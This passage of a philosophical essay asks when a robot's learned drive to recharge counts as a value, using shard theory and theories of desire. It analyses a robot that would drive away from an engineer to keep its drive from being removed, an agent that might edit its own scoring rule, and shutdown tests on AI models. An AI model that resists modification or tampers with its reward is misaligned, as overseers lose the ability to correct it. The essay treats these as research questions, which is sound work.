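Google DeepMind's last shutdown test also has this form, because the request to shut down came only after the models had finished their task. Their compliance is weaker evidence against a habit than against a drive to keep running, because finishing the task may also have removed the habit's cue. A model that habitually works around obstacles whenever a task is unfinished would also comply. Rat experiments avoid this problem by leaving the lever in place, and a test of the delivery robot should keep whatever normally triggers charging, including any parcels on the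 shelf.

Sensitivity to devaluation can also measure how goal-directed behaviour is. In the human shock experiment, responding fell 72 percentage points more for the devalued outcome than for the other. The engineer could compare how often a robot charges before and after the deliveries end.

Another approach is to propose a goal and count how often it predicts what the agent does. In the training log, the goal of delivering parcels predicts every choice all three robots make. In the six rows of the depot table, the same goal predicts all six of the planner's choices, four of the charge-seeker's and two of the habit robot's, if that robot's habit is to approach any charger in view.

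Such scores depend heavily on the choice of tests. If we predict the habit robot's behavior from the charge-seeker's goals instead, we get four out of six right. The two wrong predictions, for the dead charger and the gauge it could tell was stuck, are for the cases that separate a habit from a goal. Because the overall score could still look like fairly good evidence that the robot seeks charge, an engineer should look at which predictions failed as well as how many.

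### Changing the robot from inside

With access to a robot's internals, an engineer can run similar tests without changing the depot. If the engineer sets the robot's estimate of how likely a delivery is to zero, the planner should stop charging, even if it had wrongly expected more parcels, and the charge-seeker should continue. If the engineer instead makes the robot predict that docking won't fill the battery, both the planner and the charge-seeker should ignore the charger. The habit robot has neither prediction to change.

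Interventions of this kind require the engineer to know what a signal represents. Finding a signal that controls charging is much easier. In all three robots, the gauge reading is such a signal. Forcing it to "low" sends them all to the charger, and forcing it to "high" sends them all out. The engineer would then know that the reading causes charging, but not whether it acts through a prediction about parcels, a liking for charge or a direct connection to the wheels. The same doubt arose over the maze-solving network, where a channel that steered the mouse might have encoded a belief about the cheese.

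Experiments on rats' brains have run into this problem. In work Bouton describes, researchers trained rats extensively on one response and moderately on another, then used drugs to switch off one of two regions of the frontal cortex. Switching off the prelimbic region reduced only the moderately trained response, and switching off the infralimbic region reduced only the extensively trained one. Devaluing the food reduced both responses, so both were goal-directed, and the infralimbic region was not controlling a habit, as the drug results alone might have suggested. Bouton concludes that the infralimbic region matters for extensively trained behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is habitual.

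*Searching for Goals* leaves a similar question open about the transplanted weights that made its game-playing agent hunt cows. These weights might compute how well each action serves the goal of killing cows, or they might strengthen an immediate response to cows. A devaluation test on the altered agent could help distinguish the two, for instance by making cows impossible to kill and giving the agent a way to detect this.

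An engineer might find that the robot adds a number to every plan that ends with a full battery, but couldn't tell from the number alone what role charging plays. It could be a fixed bonus, as in the charge-seeker, or an old estimate of future deliveries, as in the planner that looks one step ahead. To tell these apart, the engineer has to find out what would change the number, either by tracing how the robot's learning updates it or by letting the robot learn that the parcels have stopped.

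## What a learned influence needs to count as a value

Suppose the engineer's tests show that a robot has a lasting drive to recharge, triggered by a low gauge reading. She says the robot values being charged, and a colleague says it doesn't. If they agree about everything the robot will do, in any depot, they may disagree only about the word "values". But if only she expects the robot to try a new kind of battery, or to move away when someone comes to remove the drive, they disagree about the robot and can find out who is right.

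The standards that philosophers have proposed for desires and values raise both kinds of question. It is a question of fact whether the robot has a particular feature, such as a feeling of attraction to the charger or an attitude towards its own drives, but how we choose to use the word "value" partly determines whether a drive needs that feature to count as one.

### The case for a broad definition

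When Turner says that someone values doing well at school, he means that in many situations something in them favours plans that lead to learning, good grades or the respect of classmates. Two students can both value school in this sense even if one practises exam technique and the other misses quizzes because she is busy reading about physics.

Turner imagines a person's liking for candy as a few thousand small rules. One rule makes the person grab candy in view. Another makes getting candy a goal for their planner when they are hungry and low on sugar, and another makes them salivate at the word "candy". The person could lose the salivation rule and still value candy. But if someone replaced the concept of candy with the concept of a flower in every rule, the person would seek flowers instead. Turner thinks whether the person still cares much about candy depends on how well the concept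 survives, how many situations it affects and how often those situations arise.

The robots differ greatly by this measure. The habit robot has only one rule about charging, and deleting it would leave nothing that makes the robot charge. The charge-seeker's bonus affects every plan that robot considers, including plans that involve chargers it has never used.

Turner also distinguishes valuing something from seeking a high grade for it. A mother could get her son to care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. In the second case, he gains by fooling her. Suppose the charge-seeker, with its bonus of 0.5 for charging, could edit its scoring rule so that a flat battery earned 5 points. If it compares plans by its present rule, editing scores 0, because it brings no charge. If it seeks the highest score it will ever compute, it edits the rule and lets its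 battery run flat. Turner claims that values work in the first way, by steering the choice of plans, and are not themselves a score to maximise.

One critic replied that the agent still has to grade plans, because something in it must judge which ones really lead to charge and which only seem to. That is fair, but the two robots would still use access to their own code differently, so Turner's distinction is more than a difference in wording.

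Turner's definition also allows a value to be active in some situations and not others, as human and animal motives are. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes rats that normally dislike an intensely salty taste but start to want it when they are short of salt, even before they have tasted it in that state. Likewise, a robot could value charge even though it ignores its charger when the battery is full. Habits also depend on context, so this answers an objection to calling the drive a value but gives no positive reason to call it one.

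Finally, Turner doesn't require people to approve of their values. He imagines a man who is kind to his wife everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes angry and abusive. If the man knows this about himself, he will avoid the house and try to get rid of the tendency. Turner calls the tendency a value that the man doesn't endorse. Many people would say the man doesn't value abusing his wife, but they would also expect him to avoid the house.

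### What kind of thing a shard is

A researcher outside the project who summarised shard theory in late 2022 complained that it didn't define a shard precisely, and he wasn't sure how to identify one even in himself. Another researcher asked what type of object a shard is. A utility function takes an outcome and returns a number, but a shard might be a policy, a utility function that applies only in certain contexts, or something else.

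Whether a shard is a policy or a utility function affects what the theory predicts. If the robot's recharging shard is a policy of driving to the charger when the battery reading is low, the robot should drive there even when the charger is dead. If the shard is a utility function that gives points for charge when the battery is low, the robot should stay away from a dead charger. Knowing only that the robot has a recharging shard isn't enough to predict which it will do.

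Turner has given part of an answer. He describes a policy as a function from mental contexts to probabilities of actions, and a shard as a part of the circuitry that computes it. A shard needn't return a number or rank outcomes, so he thinks it makes no sense to talk of maximising a shard. The researcher who had asked about types also complained that Turner used words such as "motivations" without defining them, which made it hard to tell whether his claims conflicted with other people's. Nothing the researcher had read ruled out treating shards as small agents with their own utility functions. Turner replied that an informal hypothesis can still make predictions clear enough to check. Before seeing how the maze-solving mouse behaved in new mazes, he had predicted that it would tend to go to the top-right region and search harder for cheese once there. He agreed that shard theory as a whole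 needs more precision.

Sotala suggests, more specifically, that a human value is a *concept* that groups together situations in which a person has received reward, and that the person comes to value those situations for their own sake. He cites an agent that DeepMind trained to play Atari games. Its network formed similar representations of some screens that looked different but had similar expected future reward. The delivery robot might come to group a battery charged at the dock with one that a technician has swapped in, since both are worth 0.9 once the robot is ready to leave.

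This suggests a test. If the company starts offering battery swaps, a robot with a concept of being charged should use them once it learns what they do, while a robot with a rule about driving to the dock should not. Sotala uses a legal example to make a similar point about people. American law once gave landowners control of the air above their land to an indefinite height. After aeroplanes were invented, Congress and the Supreme Court decided that planes could fly over without permission. Sotala argues that a record of which rules people preferred would not have settled the new case, because it would not have included their reasons.

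Turner and Pope estimate that most shards optimise only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat does. A thermostat's reading influences whether the heating comes on. If that counts as a decision, an ordinary thermostat lacks a value by their definition only because it has no history of reward, and a thermostat that learned a schedule from its owner's button presses would have one. Defenders of the definition can accept this, much as zoologists accept that "animal" covers both sponges and chimpanzees. But knowing that an agent has a value would then help us very little in predicting what it will do in a new situation.

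### The man who turned on radios

The best-known argument that a tendency to act isn't enough comes from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, describes Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he finds, but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. It seems wrong to say that he *wants* the radios on, and so even more wrong to say that he values having them on.

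The habit robot closely resembles this man. According to the simplest action-based theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. On this theory, the habit robot would desire to charge, but a woman who stutters would also desire to stutter. A common improvement requires a disposition to do whatever one *believes* will bring the thing about. The habit robot fails this test because it drives to a charger even when it has information that the charger is dead. The charge-seeker passes because it looks for any way to fill its battery.

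Even the improved theory has counterexamples. In one, a tennis player doesn't want to double-fault but believes that serving a certain way will make her do so, and this belief makes her so nervous that she serves that way. Some philosophers respond that a desire must have the *function* of bringing about its object, a function the tennis player's belief lacks.

Young children sometimes respond in ways that work against what they want. In a task that Sotala describes, a child points to one of two trays of treats and receives the treats from the other. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and get two, even though they understand the rule. An observer who inferred their aims from their pointing would wrongly conclude that they preferred fewer treats.

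Quinn's argument also threatens the claim that the charge-seeker values charge. The charge-seeker plans, but it can no more say what is good about being charged than the man can say what is good about turning on radios. Some philosophers say the man lacks a feeling of attraction. Others say he doesn't see turning on radios as good in any way. By either standard, all three robots fail, since nothing in their design gives them a feeling or a view about what is good. The planner doesn't value parcels, just as the charge-seeker doesn't value charge.

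Requiring a judgement of goodness seems too strict for animals, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that rats seem to want to get away from cats but probably don't represent anything as good. Requiring a feeling would include rats, but then we need to say what a feeling is. *Pleasure and Desire* argues that pleasure represents how useful something is to the animal and can be unconscious, as with the signals the gut sends to the brain about sugar and fat. On that view, a robot might have something like pleasure if an internal signal represented charge as good for it, guided its choices and trained its estimates. The charge-seeker's fixed bonus only guides its choices. Someone who thinks desire requires conscious feeling would reject this account, and behavioural tests on the robot would not settle the disagreement.

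Sotala also gives feeling an important role in values, because people can want things they don't like. He focuses on liking because he thinks wanting without liking is closer to a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. If he is right, even a strong and flexible drive to charge wouldn't be enough to count as a value.

### Desire and reward

In *Desire*, Schroeder (2006) sets out three accounts of what is essential to desire: action, pleasure and openness to learning from reward. He defends the third. In the version he developed with Nomy Arpaly, which Pober summarises, to desire something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, in the technical sense that it triggers a certain kind of learning. In their example, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, takes a step back and his partner smiles. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, he desired the smile or something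 it stood for, such as his partner's approval. On this account, the man with the radios doesn't desire to turn them on, because he has only the disposition to do so.

On this theory, the delivery robot desires deliveries and wants charge at most as a means, because a delivered parcel triggers the reward that trains it and a full battery doesn't. This is true even of the charge-seeker, whose bonus affects which plan it chooses but doesn't train it. The Auckland robot, which earns 100 for docking, would desire to dock from its first day, before it had ever found the dock.

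Pober agrees that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder have picked the wrong state. The system tracks both received and expected reward and learns from the difference. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with received reward, while Pober identifies it with expected reward. In his example, Marge has never eaten frog legs and is sure she will hate them, but she tries them out of politeness and loves them. If desire depends on what her reward system would respond to, she seems to have wanted frog legs all along. Because Pober ties desire to expected reward, his view implies that she started to want them only after tasting them.

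If the estimates of a robot's critic count as expectations in Pober's sense, the two theories disagree about several robots:

| Robot | Desires charge, by Arpaly and Schroeder's theory | Desires charge, by Pober's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for deliveries; critic puts a full battery at 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Deliveries have ended; critic still says 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Deliveries have ended; critic says 0, but the robot still charges | No | No |
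| Rewarded for docking; has never docked | Yes | No |
| Rewarded for docking; has learned to expect the reward | Yes | Yes |

The second robot resembles a person with an addiction. Pober reports evidence that in chronic addiction the reward system consistently predicts more reward from the drug than the drug delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder treat this as a faulty prediction, not a desire, and argue that addicts may therefore be less responsible for what they do. Pober replies that their argument works only if predictions are not part of desire. If the second robot keeps learning, its estimate will fall as it finds no parcels, so by Pober's theory its desire for charge will fade, even if it still charges out of habit.

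Pober acknowledges a difficulty for Arpaly and Schroeder. Suppose the reward system of the man with the radios did produce the right signal whenever he turned one on, but he was otherwise unchanged. Would he now want the radios on? The Auckland robot is much like this man, so anyone who still sees no desire in him probably won't see one in the robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a theory based on learning allows a creature to have desires even if by its nature it can neither move nor feel.

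Schroeder's best answer is that he is investigating what desires are in the brain, not analysing the everyday idea of desire. He starts with what desires typically cause, such as actions and pleasures, looks for the cause of these in the brain, and concludes that it is the reward-learning system. A discovery of this kind can conflict with what people would have guessed. But this one is about animals with that system, and it may not extend to a robot in which reward trains the policy but has none of those other effects.

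A robot with frozen weights is another hard case. It no longer learns, so by the original theory it may desire nothing, not even to make deliveries. Someone could reply that sleeping people keep their desires because their reward systems are still organised in the same way. This reply would work for a robot whose learning was only switched off, but not for one whose reward program the company had deleted.

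De Font-Reaulx distinguishes the learning signal from what the agent pursues. He argues that in people and animals, reward signals are evidence about a quantity he calls basic value, much as signals from the eye are evidence about distance. The mind tries to estimate this quantity, so it can correct its estimates by reasoning as well as by experience. Someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories. On this view, no motive is simply a means or an end, because each one is an estimate of basic value. No information could change the charge-seeker's bonus, so someone who accepted this view could reasonably call it a fixed bias rather than an estimate of basic value. They would judge it differently if the bonus fell when the robot learned that a full battery no longer did any good.

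### Dretske and the robot's history

Schroeder built on Fred Dretske, whose 1988 book *Explaining Behavior* asked how the meaning of an internal state could help explain an animal's behavior. A low gauge reading carries information about the battery. During training, the robot learned to go to its charger when the reading was low, because deliveries it attempted on a low battery without charging first usually failed. If the reading had been random, training would not have tied the trip to it. So the robot is now built to respond to the reading partly because of what the reading indicates. Dretske thought this kind of learning can turn an internal state from a mere cause of movement into something like a reason for it.

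This gives us a better way to tell the robot from a thermostat. The metal strip in an old thermostat also carries information, but an engineer connected it to the heater because it indicates temperature. The thermostat didn't learn the connection. By Dretske's standard, even the habit robot has something like a belief that its battery is low.

It doesn't follow that the robot values charge. For Dretske, an animal desires the outcome that its learning depended on, and the robot's learning depended on delivering parcels. He could say that the robot still charges because charging on a low reading led to deliveries in the past. To give it a desire for charge, the company would have to train it with a reward that depended on charge itself.

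One objection is that the verdict depends on the past. Suppose the company copies the robot's weights into a new machine that has never learned anything. The two robots would behave identically in every test, but only the first has the history that Dretske requires. A defender could reply that the copy inherits the history along with the weights, as a photocopied letter keeps the meaning of the original. The engineer and her colleague could still disagree about the copy while expecting it to do the same things.

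### Approving of one's own drives

Other philosophers distinguish valuing something from merely wanting it by how a person regards the want. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it, or at least want some other desire to determine what he does. Frankfurt contrasted this unwilling addict with a *wanton*, who acts on whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which one that is.

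The charge-seeker is a wanton in this sense. It compares plans, but it has no preference about which of its drives should decide. It may still have desires, since Frankfurt allowed that wantons do. He was asking what makes someone a person with free will, so failing his test shows only that the robot lacks one thing that can make a desire more fully someone's own.

David Lewis used a similar idea in 1989, when he proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it. A thoughtful addict may desire a high without desiring to desire it, and so doesn't value it. The robot fails this test too, but a modified version could appear to pass. Suppose a charge-seeker understands its own program, expects its battery to run low ten more times and learns that an engineer is about to remove its bonus. Ignoring discounting and points deducted for travel, the future charging it would lose is worth 5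 points under its present scoring rule. If driving away from the engineer would lose it only 1 point, it will drive away.

The robot would then protect its desire for charge, but only because keeping the desire leads to more charge. Someone offered money to develop a taste for olives may want to like olives for a similar reason, without valuing them. Resistance to modification is therefore poor evidence that an agent endorses a drive. Better evidence would be a robot that could adjust its own drives and chose to keep this one after considering everything it gained or lost from the drive, including charge.

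Gary Watson raised a more basic problem for Frankfurt in 1975. A desire about a desire is just another desire, so Frankfurt needs a reason to treat it as more truly the person's own than the first. Watson distinguished what moves people to act from what they judge worth doing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racket without valuing it. What people want can conflict with what they value, and the want may be the stronger motive.

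By Watson's standard, the robot would need judgements about what is worth doing that could conflict with its drives. If a language model controlled the robot, it could easily *write* that charging is worthwhile, but it might have copied the sentence from its training text. A better test would be whether the robot's judgement responds to reasons and affects what it does. For example, if it concluded that charging had become pointless, it might try to weaken the drive or avoid places where its gauge was likely to run low.

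Shard theorists can reply that judgements about what is worth doing must also come from somewhere, and may be learned influences like any other. In Turner's example of the holiday home, the man's concern for his wife leads him to avoid the place where his anger takes over. Shard theory can describe that conflict without a separate faculty for valuing. Pope, in his answer to Filan, also gave endorsement a role in what people call their values. The remaining disagreement with Watson is partly about whether to call the man's anger an unendorsed value or no value at all. But unlike the term "contextual influence", Watson's distinction predicts which side of the conflict the man will take when he has time to plan.

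Endorsement may also be too strict a requirement. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Her feelings and conscious choices now fit a secular life. But she still counts each day as starting at sunset, and when she plans a meal she asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. She might choose a different dinner if she asked instead whether to have something spicy. Aronowitz argues that Masha still values parts of her old life, because those values survive in how she divides up her options.

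Charge could still affect a robot's choices in the same way after an engineer deletes its bonus for charge. Suppose the robot still divides its jobs into those near a charger and those far from one. It picks the group with the higher average value, then the best job in that group. The nearby jobs are worth 4, 5 and 6, and the distant ones 1, 3 and 8. The nearby group has the higher average, 5 against 4, so the robot takes the job worth 6 and misses the one worth 8.

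This robot wouldn't pass Lewis's or Watson's test, and it might not even have a desire for charge. Aronowitz accepts that a narrower notion of caring that depends only on active valuing may be useful. She also notes that people divide up possibilities for many reasons, including the layout of buildings. The robot might sort jobs by their distance from a charger only because chargers are convenient landmarks, so the engineer would need to know how it came to sort them that way.

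### When prediction is enough

Daniel Dennett argued that something has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent that has them. He called this strategy the *intentional stance*. On this view, having beliefs and desires doesn't require a feeling, a judgement or a particular kind of circuit. Dennett was willing to apply the stance even to thermostats, though he thought we gain little by doing so because their mechanism is so simple.

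The charge-seeker easily meets Dennett's standard. Suppose the engineer can independently switch five features of the depot between two settings, such as where the charger is and whether it works, giving 32 possible depots. If she knows how much the robot wants charge and parcels and what it knows about its surroundings, she can work out what it will do in each depot. For the habit robot, the rule "go to the charger when the gauge reads low" is simpler and more accurate than any account of what it wants. The standard therefore supports saying that the charge-seeker wants charge, and gives a practical reason not to say so of the habit robot.

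Attributing a desire to the robot only after seeing what it did is much less useful. In the debate over what type of object a shard is, one participant pointed out that modelling a policy as pursuing a reward can be useful even if no part of the network computes that reward. Turner agreed that people can nearly always describe behaviour this way afterwards, but said the real test is which description best predicts what a network will do in a new situation. For example, most of the rewards that fitted the mouse's training would not have led it to look for cheese in new mazes.

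Critics of Dennett say that his standard is too easy to meet. A robot could pass the same tests as the charge-seeker by storing the right action for each of the 32 depots and looking it up, without planning or wanting anything. Dennett's best reply is that such a table quickly becomes too large to be practical. With 50 yes-or-no features instead of five, it would need more than a thousand trillion entries, so a machine that copes well with that many depots almost certainly isn't just looking up answers. This reply works for complex environments, but a depot may be simple enough for a table.

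Dennett's standard is also mainly about wanting, and a person can want things without valuing them. But it can account for endorsement when that helps predict behavior. An observer who knows only that the man in Turner's example becomes abusive in the holiday home can predict how he will behave there. To predict that he will cancel the booking, the observer also has to know that he doesn't want to be abusive.
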